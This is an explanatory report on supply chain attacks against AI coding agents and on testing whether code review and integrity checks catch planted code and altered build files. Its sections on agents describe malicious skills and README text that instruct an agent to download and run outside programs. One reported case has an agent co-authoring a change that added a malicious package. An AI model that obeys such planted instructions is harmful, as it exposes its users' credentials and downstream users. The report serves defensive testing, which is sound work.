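# Supply chain attacks on AI agents: do code review and integrity checks catch planted code and altered build files?

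## How outside code reaches an AI agent and where it is checked

A supply chain attack reaches its target through software, a tool or a service that the target trusts. The attacker does not need to break into the victim's machine, because the victim fetches and runs the altered code during ordinary work. Such attacks are older than AI agents, but coding agents are a newer kind of target. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is an AI system that reads and writes files, runs commands and installs software to complete a programming task. It installs and runs other people's code by itself, often with nobody watching.

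Defenders rely mostly on code review and integrity checks. In code review, people and programs look for anything the code does that it shouldn't. Integrity checks compare files to detect any that have been swapped or altered. Security teams test both by inserting harmless stand-ins for malicious code and counting how many go undetected.

A hypothetical company runs a small web service for booking clinic appointments, and a coding agent maintains it. The service uses one outside package, a library that parses dates. The agent uses one skill, a folder of instructions and scripts for deploying the service. The company's staff wrote the one build script, which turns the source code into the finished program.

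The date package is a dependency, meaning outside code that a program needs. It is a direct dependency because the service lists it. The packages it needs in turn are transitive dependencies, which the company never chose. Installing an average package from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to work by Zimmermann and colleagues cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026).

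### Eight stages from author to agent

Code that reaches an agent is written, stored in a repository, reviewed, built, published, downloaded, loaded and run. Most of this path matches the threat model in Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification that groups attacks by where they happen. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, added a track for writing, reviewing and managing source code. SLSA has no stage for an agent that loads instructions, so this report adds the loading stage.

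At the writing stage, only the author can alter the code, and usually nobody else looks at it. The date package's author is a maintainer the company has never met, while the build script's author is an employee or the agent. If the author plants malicious code, a later check has to catch it. SLSA has no direct control against a malicious producer. Consumers have to weigh the size of the user base and the producer's reputation, which SLSA calls "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

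The author then puts the code in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Anyone with write access can change the code there, as can an administrator, the hosting service's staff, or someone who has stolen one of their passwords. In one real case listed by SLSA, an attacker got into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes. The checks at this stage are rules that forbid adding code directly to the main branch or rewriting the history afterwards. They offer little protection if an administrator can temporarily switch them off.

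Review is the first stage at which someone other than the author reads the code to see what it does. The author proposes a change by opening a pull request, which contains the changed lines (the diff) and a description, and a colleague or an AI reviewer accepts or rejects it. At the same time, the code host often runs the project's tests through a workflow, a series of automated steps that test, build or publish software. The author can still alter the proposal after a reviewer has approved it, so SLSA's strictest source level cancels an approval whenever the proposal changes. Rules like this don't ensure that the reviewer notices a problem. SLSA lists two such threats, a change that tricks its reviewer and a reviewer who approves without reading, and marks both as "not currently addressed".

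It matters who reviews the code, and that differs for each component. The company's staff review the build script. The date package's maintainers review the package, if it has more than one maintainer, and the company has to trust their review. The skill may have had a single author and no reviewer.

In the build stage, a machine turns source code into an artifact, the finished file that users download. Build files, such as the company's build script, workflow files and install scripts, contain the instructions for this process. Anyone who can edit a build file, or get into the build machine or its tools, can change the artifact without changing the program's main source code that the reviewer read. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, an implant on the build platform added malicious behaviour during each build. The main check on this stage is provenance, a signed record of the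 source, commit and build system an artifact came from. Skills made of text and scripts mostly skip this stage because they have nothing to compile.

Publication attaches the artifact to a name in a registry, a public service from which people download packages or skills, such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Anyone who holds the maintainer's credentials can attach a different file to that name. SLSA rates this as the most direct threat on the path and the easiest to carry out. An attacker published a malicious version of the npm package event-stream with no matching change to the source code, so a reader of the repository would have found nothing. In a larger case in March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, and published versions that pulled in a malicious dependency (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026,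 *Batten Down Your Packages*). The registry removed those versions within three hours.

Checks at publication mostly verify who is publishing. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), automated tokens that skip two-factor login will no longer be able to publish directly from around January 2027, and a person will have to approve each release that such a token stages. This should make a stolen token much less useful, but the person approving the release isn't required to read the code.

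When the company installs the date package, its package manager requests the package by name from the registry and downloads a file. A lockfile in the company's repository records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, normally with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the downloaded file's hash differs from the recorded one, the installation stops. Those who run the registry or a copy of it can alter the code at this stage, as can anyone who breaks in. In October 2026 a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that Cursor's marketplace served it for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. These users had requested the extension by its correct name but received the tampered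 file. Cursor found no evidence of tampering in the official distribution.

Installing a package can run code from it before anyone uses it. An npm package may contain install scripts, which npm runs around the time it unpacks the files. GitHub explains that attackers favour these scripts because they can steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for someone to use the package. Some packages legitimately need install scripts, so GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes a compromise, in force since July 2026. npm ignores install scripts from dependencies unless the project has put the package on a list of exceptions in its repository. This protects only teams that have upgraded, and attackers can avoid it by planting code that runs when the package is used. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026)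 describes a package with millions of recorded downloads that hid its loader this way and used no install script.

Agents differ most from ordinary programs in how they load outside code, because they read their dependencies' documentation. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides the loading of a skill into three steps. The agent reads a short header at the start of a session, reads the main instructions when a user's request matches the skill's description, and then runs the scripts those instructions call for. Agents also read the tool descriptions supplied by tool servers, which are programs that offer them tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill's author can change all this in the next update, and so can anyone who can edit the README file or the agent's settings in a repository. Some companies scan skills first, but where they don't, the only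 check is the agent's own judgement.

At the last stage the code runs. The date package runs inside the booking service, the skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions, and the build script runs with whatever access the build machine has. Once running, malicious code can download more code without any change to the original file. Defences at this stage include sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can access), rules about network connections, and logs. A sandbox covers only what runs inside it. Tensorlake sells isolated environments for running AI agents, and on 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious release of its software kit on npm about 11 minutes after publication. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that developers install the kit on their own workstations and build machines, outside the product's isolation,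 and that the malicious code ran at installation.

### Is the change acceptable, and is this the approved file?

A reviewer judges whether a change is acceptable, while an integrity check tests only whether a file is the one that someone approved or published. The result of that check doesn't depend on what the code does, so an approved file that steals passwords would pass. SLSA describes the link between review and integrity checking as whether "the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned".

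Suppose the maintainer of the date package adds a few lines that send the server's passwords to an outside address, then builds and publishes the package in the usual way. The file that reaches the company passes every integrity check because its fingerprint matches and its provenance record is accurate, but any competent reviewer who read the code would reject it.

Now suppose the maintainer is honest, and two people have reviewed the source code and correctly found nothing wrong. A thief then uses the maintainer's token to replace the published file. An integrity check will catch the replacement if the company compares the file with a record from before the theft. If the company first installs the package after the swap, its lockfile will record the fingerprint of the thief's file, and later checks against that lockfile will pass.

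A failed integrity check doesn't prove malice. If the maintainer rebuilds the same source with a newer compiler, the fingerprint may change while the behaviour stays the same, so someone still has to find out why the files differ.

### What changes when an agent does the installing

Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" for the lack of any check between reading a package's name in a document and running its code. The gap existed before agents, but in their account it was tolerable because developers paused briefly before pressing enter and might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. An agent told to set up a project reads the documentation and installs what it lists, with the developer's permissions. Bagmar and Saraf examined four harnesses, the software around a model that runs its commands and controls its permissions. Claude Code showed the user each command for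 approval, while the other three, in the settings tested, ran commands immediately. None of the four automatically checked a package's name, version or source before installing it.

It is unclear how much protection the pause gave. Bagmar and Saraf cite research showing that developers judge packages by reputation and seldom read the code, and their own experiments compared agents with each other and included no group of human developers. Losing the pause removes a weak check that may have been the only one.

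Agents also treat text as instructions, so a file with no code in it can do damage. Guo and colleagues describe a malicious skill posing as a helper for Google Workspace. A section headed "Prerequisites" told the agent to download and run a program from an outside address, and the agent followed this as ordinary guidance. SLSA already advises against exempting documentation from two-person review, because someone might disguise a program as a text file. When an agent reads the repository, a sentence in the README can be enough, without a disguised program. Yet teams often merge documentation-only pull requests automatically, according to Bagmar and Saraf.

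Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* notes that current agents can run shell commands, read secrets stored on the machine and call outside services. The agent in the example needs a key to deploy the booking service, probably another for the repository, and a third to pay for the model it runs on. The tampered Claude Code extension sent its operator the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like keys or passwords, in effect giving the operator a list of machines to return to. The security company CloudSEK, quoted in Business Standard, warns that copied credentials can stay usable for weeks or months after the malicious package is removed.

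### Victim, reviewer, author

In the cases described so far, the agent has mostly been the victim. It installs the date package or loads the skill, and the attack acts through it. Companies also use agents as reviewers, to check pull requests and packages for anything that looks malicious. Tests of these reviewers should measure missed attacks and false alarms, which waste people's time. An agent can also write a change itself, which raises the question of who reviews it.

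One agent can hold several of these roles. Vanderlee and Carrera recount reports that North Korean attackers uploaded malicious packages with cryptocurrency themes, and that an AI coding agent then co-authored a change that added one of them to a legitimate trading project. The agent was deceived, and the change it helped write exposed everyone who used the project to the malicious package.

SLSA's rules for robot accounts, which are accounts operated by software, apply here with little adjustment. Two people should review every change, including changes that a robot wrote. Someone who controls both a robot account and a personal account can propose a change with one and approve it with the other. At the booking company, an employee who can steer the agent and approve its pull requests could do the same. SLSA therefore suggests barring robots from contributing or reviewing, or asking for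 more human reviewers when they do.

### How many malicious packages there are

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) counts 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025 across npm, PyPI and three other public sources. The count is Sonatype's own, and the company sells tools that block such packages. The count is also broad, since Sonatype classes 55.9% of the packages as repository abuse, which includes mass uploads meant to collect crypto tokens or clicks on spam links, and another 27.5% as potentially unwanted, which includes empty packages. Over 99% of the year's total was on npm, where a single campaign created more than 150,000 packages in a couple of days.

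Packages that steal secrets make up 3.9%, or roughly 17,700 if that share holds for the whole year's count. According to Business Standard, the security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious packages of all kinds in 2025. That is less than a twentieth of Sonatype's total, and most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two companies examine and what they call malicious. Neither total measures how many machines ran the code, so the altered versions of axios would add only a handful to either one.

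## How teams plant test code and score the result

The booking company can't tell from a count of malicious packages whether its own checks would stop one, so its security team can run a simulated compromise to find out. The team sends a harmless stand-in, called a planted change, along the path a real attack would take and records which checks detect it.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, includes a test in which an organisation introduces "known benign code" into its system at intervals it chooses, then verifies that its tools detected the code and that incident reporting followed. The entry gives no method for choosing the code or scoring the result. Researchers who build security benchmarks have worked out most of those details.

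### Running the test

The team picks one of the eight stages and writes down which check should flag the planted change there. They do this before the test because afterwards almost any alert can look like a success. A sensible first test for the booking company is to plant a change in a pull request, where a colleague or an AI reviewer should object to it.

Someone then makes the change and confirms on a separate machine that it works. Guo and colleagues had a model write 3,757 candidate malicious skills and ran each one with a coding agent in a monitored container. Only 3,214 passed. Without that step, about one in seven of their "malicious" samples might have been duds, and a scanner that ignored a dud would have lost marks for it. (For attacks made only of instructions, they also accepted samples that the agent recognised and refused, so a pass doesn't always mean that the attack worked.)

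After containing the malicious change, testers need to mix it with benign ones. If every change in the test is malicious, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The benign changes also need to be hard to judge, so the booking company's set should include changes to the login code and to anything that opens network connections. For their benign set, Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public skill marketplace, because attackers most often impersonate popular skills and a false alarm on one affects the most people. They took the marketplace's own screening as evidence that these skills were safe, so a few could be malicious without anyone knowing.

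The company then runs its normal process with the usual reviewers, deadlines and tools. If it gives its AI reviewer a special prompt for the day, the test measures how the reviewer performs with that prompt instead of the one it normally uses.

After scoring, the team reverts the change, cancels any fake credentials, clears stored copies of the build and checks that a fresh artifact matches the one from before the test. Leftover package names are a particular hazard. If the planted package existed only in the company's private registry, a stranger could later publish something under the same name in a public one, and a build might fetch it if the name is still in a dependency list. Wrong names do remain in such lists. Bagmar and Saraf found "tdqm", a misspelling of the popular Python package tqdm, in over 960 dependency files on GitHub, though that count includes copies of the same project.

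### Reversing an old security fix

An easy way to get a realistic flaw is to take a project that has fixed a vulnerability and reverse the published fix. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) built the test pull requests in *SEVRA-BENCH* this way. The project once shipped the flaw, so it is certainly a real vulnerability in real code.

But most of these flaws began as accidents. Code that fails to check its input looks different from code that sends passwords to an outside address, so a reviewer's score on the first kind is weak evidence about the second. A reversed fix may be easier to spot than the original mistake, because it often does little except delete a safety check. Reviewers can also find the answer in the repository's history, so Melo and colleagues collapsed it before the test.

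A harder problem is that an AI reviewer may have seen the published fix during training. If it remembers the fix, it will score better than it would on a new flaw. It's unclear how much this matters, because the available measurements come from related tasks and give conflicting results.

*CheckerBench* (2026) covers agents that write rules for finding vulnerabilities. Its researchers renamed the identifiers in 100 tasks and tested whether models could still name the exact entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. The share they could name fell from 10% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their success rates on the tasks fell by only 3 and 2 percentage points, so the models had remembered some of the cases but gained little from it. *PentestEval* (2025), which covers simulated break-ins, reports no consistent advantage on vulnerabilities published before a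 model's training cutoff. In *BenchChecker* (2026), however, closed models did significantly worse at fixing bugs once the researchers removed samples that had probably been in the training data.

*RustMizan* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. Its researchers found no overall sign of memorisation in four models. They then trained models on the test data, which raised the models' scores for locating the flawed lines by 47 to 72 points. Altering the code lowered those scores by 44 to 77 points. Memorisation can therefore greatly raise the score of a model trained on the exact test, while ordinary exposure to public code seems to have less effect.

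Renaming identifiers is one remedy. *JavaVulBench* (2026) uses another, separating results for flaws published before each model's cutoff from results for those published after it. The booking company could more simply undo fixes that it made in its own private repository and never published.

### Replaying a real attack

Replays use code that attackers wrote. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) rebuilt seven attacks from documented incidents, five of them with the real malicious software. They followed each attack past installation to the theft of data. When a sample had no working way to send data out, they attached their own control server and otherwise left its behaviour unchanged. This preserves the order of events and the odd details that an invented attack tends to lack.

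Every replayed attack is one that somebody has already caught, so makers of malicious-code detectors have probably studied the same samples, and a replay may measure how well a detector recognises old attacks. A few sources can also dominate a collection of real attacks. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 81% came from two accounts. When they scored detectors on those skills alone, the detection rate of VirusTotal, which passes a file to many antivirus engines, shifted by 66 points, and the tool moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. That test would have badly misled a company choosing a detector about how well it catches other kinds of attack.

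### Writing new samples

A hand-written change can fit the company's code and the risks it worries about, and it hasn't been shown to any model. For example, an engineer at the booking company might add a few lines that copy a fake appointment record to a second location. But people write few samples and only plant attacks they can think of. An author who also runs the review process knows its weak points and may unintentionally target or avoid them.

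Guo and colleagues used a model to write thousands of test samples, with roughly 30 working samples for each of 108 combinations of delivery method, malicious behaviour and position in the skill. Testing every combination equally exposes blind spots that a collection of real attacks would hide. But attackers don't spread their effort evenly, so the average score across the 108 combinations doesn't estimate how a detector performs against the attacks now in circulation.

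Model-written code may also have recognisable patterns that a detector could learn to flag. The confirmation step adds another bias because it gave each skill six minutes to act inside the container, so an attack that waits a day would probably have failed the check and been excluded.

Given how far the VirusTotal result moved, a team should use at least two of these sources and report a separate score for each.

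### Containing the planted change

Even a harmless change can cause trouble if it leaves the test environment, because strangers might install it or an automated system might copy it into a release. Teams usually guard against this by building a small replica of the real environment. They put the planted package in a private registry that only the test machines can reach, and a copy of the repository on an isolated code host. They also block every network connection except one to a collection server they control.

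The planted code should do only enough to prove that it ran. It can write a small file or send the collection server a canary token, a random string that appears nowhere else. When the token arrives, the team knows which planted change ran and on which machine, without any real data leaving the organization. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use canary tokens to verify findings when they probe deployed agents.

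Some tests need behaviour that looks more like theft. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of agents' resistance to hidden instructions, used a test package that searched an invented user's files and sent a redacted report to a mailbox the evaluators controlled.

But containment can change the result. Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents would install packages from an untrusted registry, first with the registry on the same machine and then at an external address. They ran the same model in two harnesses. One harness caught the local registry in all 10 runs and the external one in none. The other caught the local registry in 9 of 30 runs and the external one in all 10. A team that tested only with a local registry, which is the safer way to test, would have picked the wrong harness for stopping external attacks.

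Harmless markers raise a similar problem, because code that only writes a file lacks most of the traits that a malicious-code detector looks for. The detector may be right not to flag it. Either the marker needs some realistic behaviour aimed at fake data, or the team shouldn't count the lack of an alert as a miss.

### Testing build files

Teams usually expect a reviewer to object to a change planted in source code. A reviewer may never see a change to a build file, so teams have to work out who or what should flag it.

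If the team plants a change to the booking company's build script in a pull request, the reviewer should object as usual. If the team instead alters the copy on the build machine, the repository stays clean and the reviewer sees no change. A file monitor that compares the script with the approved version should then raise the alarm. NIST asks for tools like this, which detect unauthorised changes to software, and for a defined response when they find one. The team could also leave the script alone and alter a tool that the build machine uses. A monitor watching the script will then correctly raise no alarm. To detect the change, someone would have to rebuild the same source on an independent machine and compare the two artifacts, which works only if the build is reproducible.

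Yang and colleagues argue more generally that each layer of an AI system needs its own kind of evidence. For build files, the team can also get a misleading result if it doesn't check that the build used the altered file. Build systems often reuse stored results to save time, so the planted change may never run. If it doesn't run, the artifact will match the independent rebuild and the company will appear safe. The benign set needs changes that trigger the same alarms, such as a compiler update or an approved edit to the script.

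Some published laboratory exercises reach this stage. In one of the seven attacks that Tan and colleagues rebuilt, the intruder gets in through an exposed service, finds leftover credentials for the build system and alters an artifact that others will download. The researchers labelled 377 of 9,774 log records as traces of the attack, all of them in system event logs, which code reviewers don't normally read. Bagmar and Saraf altered a Makefile, a common type of build file, so that installation used a different package source. They scored the runs by checking which packages were installed and where they came from.

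### Counting hits and false alarms

Before scoring, the team has to decide what counts as a hit. A reviewer might reject the planted change only because it has no tests. That verdict is correct, but the reviewer has missed the planted flaw and would probably accept the same change with tests attached. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), on security review of pull requests, therefore gives separate scores for reaching the correct verdict, identifying the planted flaw, and supporting the finding with evidence from the repository.

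Scoring what happened is also safer than scoring what an agent reports. Bagmar and Saraf inspected each test machine after the run to see what the agent had installed. They also read the transcript, because a missing package can mean that the agent refused it or that the installation crashed for an unrelated reason. Testers should also keep information that only they have out of the score. Tan and colleagues kept logs from the attacker's side to establish what had happened, but excluded them when measuring what a defender could have seen.

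Four formulas cover most of what a team needs:

- Detection rate = planted changes flagged ÷ all planted changes
- False positive rate = benign changes flagged ÷ all benign changes
- Balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2
- Precision = planted changes flagged ÷ all changes flagged

Here is an invented result for the booking company, with 40 planted changes among 160 benign ones.

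| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Benign | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The detection rate is 30/40, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 8/160, or 5%. Balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 0.95)/2, or 85%. It's more useful here than ordinary accuracy because a reviewer who approved everything would be right about 160 of the 200 changes, which gives an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. A tool can also fail by flagging almost everything. Guo and colleagues tried several tools designed for other purposes, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills. Even if it had caught every malicious skill, its balanced accuracy would have been barely above 50%.

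Precision is 30/38, or 79%, but this figure depends on the share of changes in the test that are malicious. If the company handles 2,000 pull requests in a year and two are malicious, at the same detection and false alarm rates it can expect 1.5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of roughly 1.5%. A test in which a fifth of the changes are malicious can't measure precision realistically, but the team can estimate it from those two rates and a guess at how common attacks are.

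### How many trials are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 planted changes out of 30. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095, so a perfect score still allows a true miss rate of up to about 10% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Ten catches out of ten allow a miss rate of up to about 26%, and a team needs 299 trials without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

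Mixed results leave even more uncertainty. Bagmar and Saraf ran many of their scenarios 10 times for each agent, and they calculate that 6 catches in 10 runs are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. They call an agent setup a reliable detector only when the whole range is above 50%.

These sums are valid only if the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Some of Bagmar and Saraf's 30-run results come from ten packages tried three times each. If the package alone decides the outcome, the effective sample size is ten. Melo and colleagues' full set of 2,250 pull requests likewise consists of 150 code changes, each with 15 different descriptions. Repeats show how consistent a reviewer is, but a team needs more distinct changes to learn how the reviewer handles unfamiliar attacks.

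The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A reviewer that raises none on 30 benign changes could still have a false positive rate of about 10%, which would mean nearly 200 false alarms a year for the booking company. Tests of people in a small company will give only a rough answer, because two colleagues can't review hundreds of changes in an afternoon as an AI reviewer can.

### Blocking, late alerts and discovery weeks later

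The 75% detection rate in the example doesn't show when the planted changes were detected. The team may have stopped only half of the 40 attacks, with the reviewer blocking 20 changes, a monitor raising an alert on 6 more after the merge, and an audit finding another 4 three weeks later.

The timing of a warning matters because an install script can steal credentials before the alert arrives, and the company then has to replace every key the machine could reach. Bagmar and Saraf therefore count it as a failure when an agent installs a bad package and then warns about it, but they record this separately from a silent installation. The late warning still has some value because it prompts the user to start cleaning up.

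For each planted change, the team should record when it was merged, when the code first ran, when the first alert fired, and when someone acted on that alert. NIST's test covers reporting as well as detection, so an alert that nobody reads fails it. The team's own test also needs a fixed end date, because a team that stops watching after one week can't know what an audit in the third week would have found.

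Whether a company can discover an attack afterward depends on which logs it keeps. In Tan and colleagues' attacks, the best single source of logs recovered fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps. Combining two complementary sources recovered about 1.6 times as many, and the choice of sources mattered more than the number. An audit may therefore miss an attack because the company kept the wrong logs.

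### Should reviewers know about the test?

A reviewer who knows that today's pull requests include a planted change will read them more carefully than usual, so an announced test measures the reviewer's best performance. An unannounced test measures the ordinary review an attacker would face, but it can leave staff feeling tricked.

The booking company could get its staff to agree in advance that planted changes will appear during the year, and tell only two or three people when. One of them must be able to stop a release, so that a planted change can't reach a clinic. Afterwards the team tells the reviewers which changes it planted and reports results for the group rather than for each person, since a reviewer who expects blame for a miss has a reason to reject everything.

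A warning can also change how an AI reviewer behaves. Melo and colleagues gave their reviewers an ordinary review prompt with no mention of security, to see whether the task alone would lead them to raise concerns. Bagmar and Saraf also left security out of their basic prompt. When they added security instructions, agents improved only on the type of problem the instructions named. A company should therefore test with the prompt it uses every day, and report any test with a warning separately.

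### Testing on other people's projects

The booking company can authorise a test on its own staff, but not on the maintainers of the date package. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* set out the clearest rules for this situation. Anyone may study the project's public code and mailing lists, but researchers who experiment on developers must get explicit agreement from each person involved and give them full disclosure. Developers have agreed to receive contributions made in good faith, and under the guidelines that agreement does not cover deliberately flawed patches. This rules out the method of the University of Minnesota's kernel study, in which researchers sent such patches to maintainers without asking them first.

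The kernel developers object that false patches waste time, make maintainers suspicious of the contributor's whole organisation, and put the software's users at risk if a flaw slips through. Those users never agreed to the test, so a maintainer's consent alone can't justify letting a planted change into a public release.

Full disclosure makes a surprise test difficult, because a maintainer who has heard all the details knows what to look for. The researchers could give maintainers a period of several months instead of exact dates, but the kernel's rules would still require each maintainer to agree to this. A company testing its own reviewers or an AI system doesn't need to involve the maintainers. It can copy the public code to an isolated host, as Melo and colleagues did, and plant the change there.

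Researchers also have responsibilities to the project after the test. The kernel community asks them to share preliminary findings before publication, especially on security. If the booking company finds a real flaw in the date package during its test, it should tell the maintainers privately and, if it can, send a working fix.

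## What human reviewers catch

Human reviewers miss many security flaws, including common ones that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. The experiments that showed this used the kinds of mistake that honest programmers make. There is much less evidence about deliberately malicious code, and most of it comes from two episodes, in 2020 and 2026, in which strangers sent bad code to real maintainers.

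### Experiments with known flaws

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a version of Anchor CMS, a small blogging web application, with seven known vulnerabilities. The researchers had inserted some of these. No developer found all seven, and the average was 2.33, or about 33%. More experienced developers weren't reliably better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist.

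Adding reviewers helps, but some flaws are harder to find than others, and people tend to miss the same ones. If every flaw were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers who each miss two-thirds of the flaws would together miss (2/3)³, or about 30%. The actual share is probably higher.

Edmundson's developers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, whereas a colleague who reviews a pull request for the booking company mostly wants to know whether the change works. Braz and colleagues studied a situation closer to the colleague's in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), an online experiment with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, and they found the flaw more often when the code made a possible attack visible. When the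 researchers told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, many found it on the second look, but 60 people, or 41% of all participants, still didn't.

Some of these reviewers missed the flaw because they weren't thinking about security, and others because they couldn't recognise it. A reminder can help only the first group. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested reminders with 150 participants. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the change under review.

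That is a large effect for one sentence of instruction, and the booking company could add such a sentence to its review template today. But the effect may not last. Participants read the request once, just before a short task, while the company's staff would see it on every pull request for years and might stop noticing it.

The participants in these online experiments also reviewed unfamiliar code, with no colleagues to ask and nothing at stake if they were wrong. A maintainer who has worked on a project for ten years might do better, or might miss problems by skimming when tired.

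None of the three experiments tested whether people notice malicious code. A missing safety check is easy to overlook, while a line that steals passwords may look odd to anyone who reads it. But an attacker can choose where to put that line and how to disguise it. A 33% detection rate for accidental flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for planted ones.

### Changes written by AI agents

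People seem to take more care over security-related changes written by AI agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined how people on GitHub handled pull requests from five coding agents. They merged security-related pull requests less often than others and took longer to decide. For Claude Code, the median time was 5.13 hours for security-related pull requests and 1.71 hours for the rest. The gap was about 5.5 hours for GitHub Copilot and 16 hours for Devin, an agent that works largely unattended. At least some of the extra time went to discussion and corrections rather than waiting.

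These figures measure effort and can't give a detection rate, because nobody planted flaws in the pull requests and counted how many the reviewers found. The extra care also depends on a change looking security-related, which an attacker would try to avoid. Reviewers often settled changes to configuration or compliance faster than changes that added or extended a security mechanism. That could be a weakness, because a configuration change can alter where a program gets its dependencies or what an agent is allowed to do.

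### Why a reviewer misses a flaw

Reviewers usually get no extra time to read a large change. SmartBear, which sells review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in the 2000s and found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line once a change grew past 200 to 400 lines. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss more flaws in large changes, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, and large changes may include long stretches of routine code with few defects. Still, the booking company loses little by asking its agent to split big pull requests.

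The order of the files matters too. Code hosts usually list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name affects whether a reviewer reaches it fresh or tired. Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, put two unrelated defects in two files, swapped the files' positions and asked 106 people to review the change. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half the reviewers would find the defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last. Position made no difference to the other defect. Build files and scripts often come late in an alphabetical list, and a reviewer can avoid the problem without extra work by opening them first.

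Reviewers also tend to focus on whether the code works. Asking them about security had an eightfold effect, which suggests that this habit explains many of the misses. An attacker can exploit it by combining planted code with a useful feature or a real bug fix, which gives the reviewer something to test and approve.

Trust in the author can make a reviewer less careful, but measurements of how many flaws get through as a result are hard to find. The person behind the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, contributed to the project for more than two years before planting it. Experiments in which paid strangers review anonymous code can't reproduce a relationship like that.

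Sometimes the reviewer never sees the relevant lines. GitHub collapses files it classes as generated, including many lockfiles, until the reviewer clicks to open them. For a binary file, such as a compiled program, the review screen typically shows only that the file changed. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that invisible characters meant for languages written from right to left can also make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. The paper demonstrated the problem in several programming languages but did not measure how many reviewers it would fool. GitHub now warns about files that contain these characters.

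Telling reviewers to look harder won't help them catch text that doesn't show on screen. The booking company would do better to have a program flag invisible characters, and to reject binaries unless someone can explain where they came from.

### The "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to test whether someone could get a vulnerability through review by presenting it as a small improvement, and they called such patches "hypocrite commits". Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, argued that this was practical. As a safeguard, the researchers said, they would point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good,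 and ask the maintainer not to apply it.

The researchers sent only five patches, from two false accounts, according to the Linux news site LWN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake. In another, the intended bug didn't work, so the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had noticed the bug. Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* counts four vulnerable patches instead of three, and also reports that maintainers rejected them all.

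Maintainers rejected all three patches, but three patches are too few to show much about how good the review was. The result is consistent with maintainers accepting up to 63% of such patches, by the same calculation as for a reviewer with a perfect score. A rejection for some other reason also doesn't count as a detection. The patches came from unknown accounts, so the study couldn't test what happens when a trusted contributor sends one.

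The dispute became public in April 2021, after other patches from the university raised suspicion. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who manages the kernel's stable releases, banned the university from contributing, and kernel developers began removing its earlier work. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents the kernel community, soon said that the suspected patches appeared to have been submitted in good faith.

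The board then organised an audit of the university's past contributions. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the audit found none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the mainline kernel. The audit covered 435 commits (recorded code changes). Most were sound, but 39 needed fixing. These were apparently honest mistakes that had passed normal review, and not all of them were necessarily security flaws.

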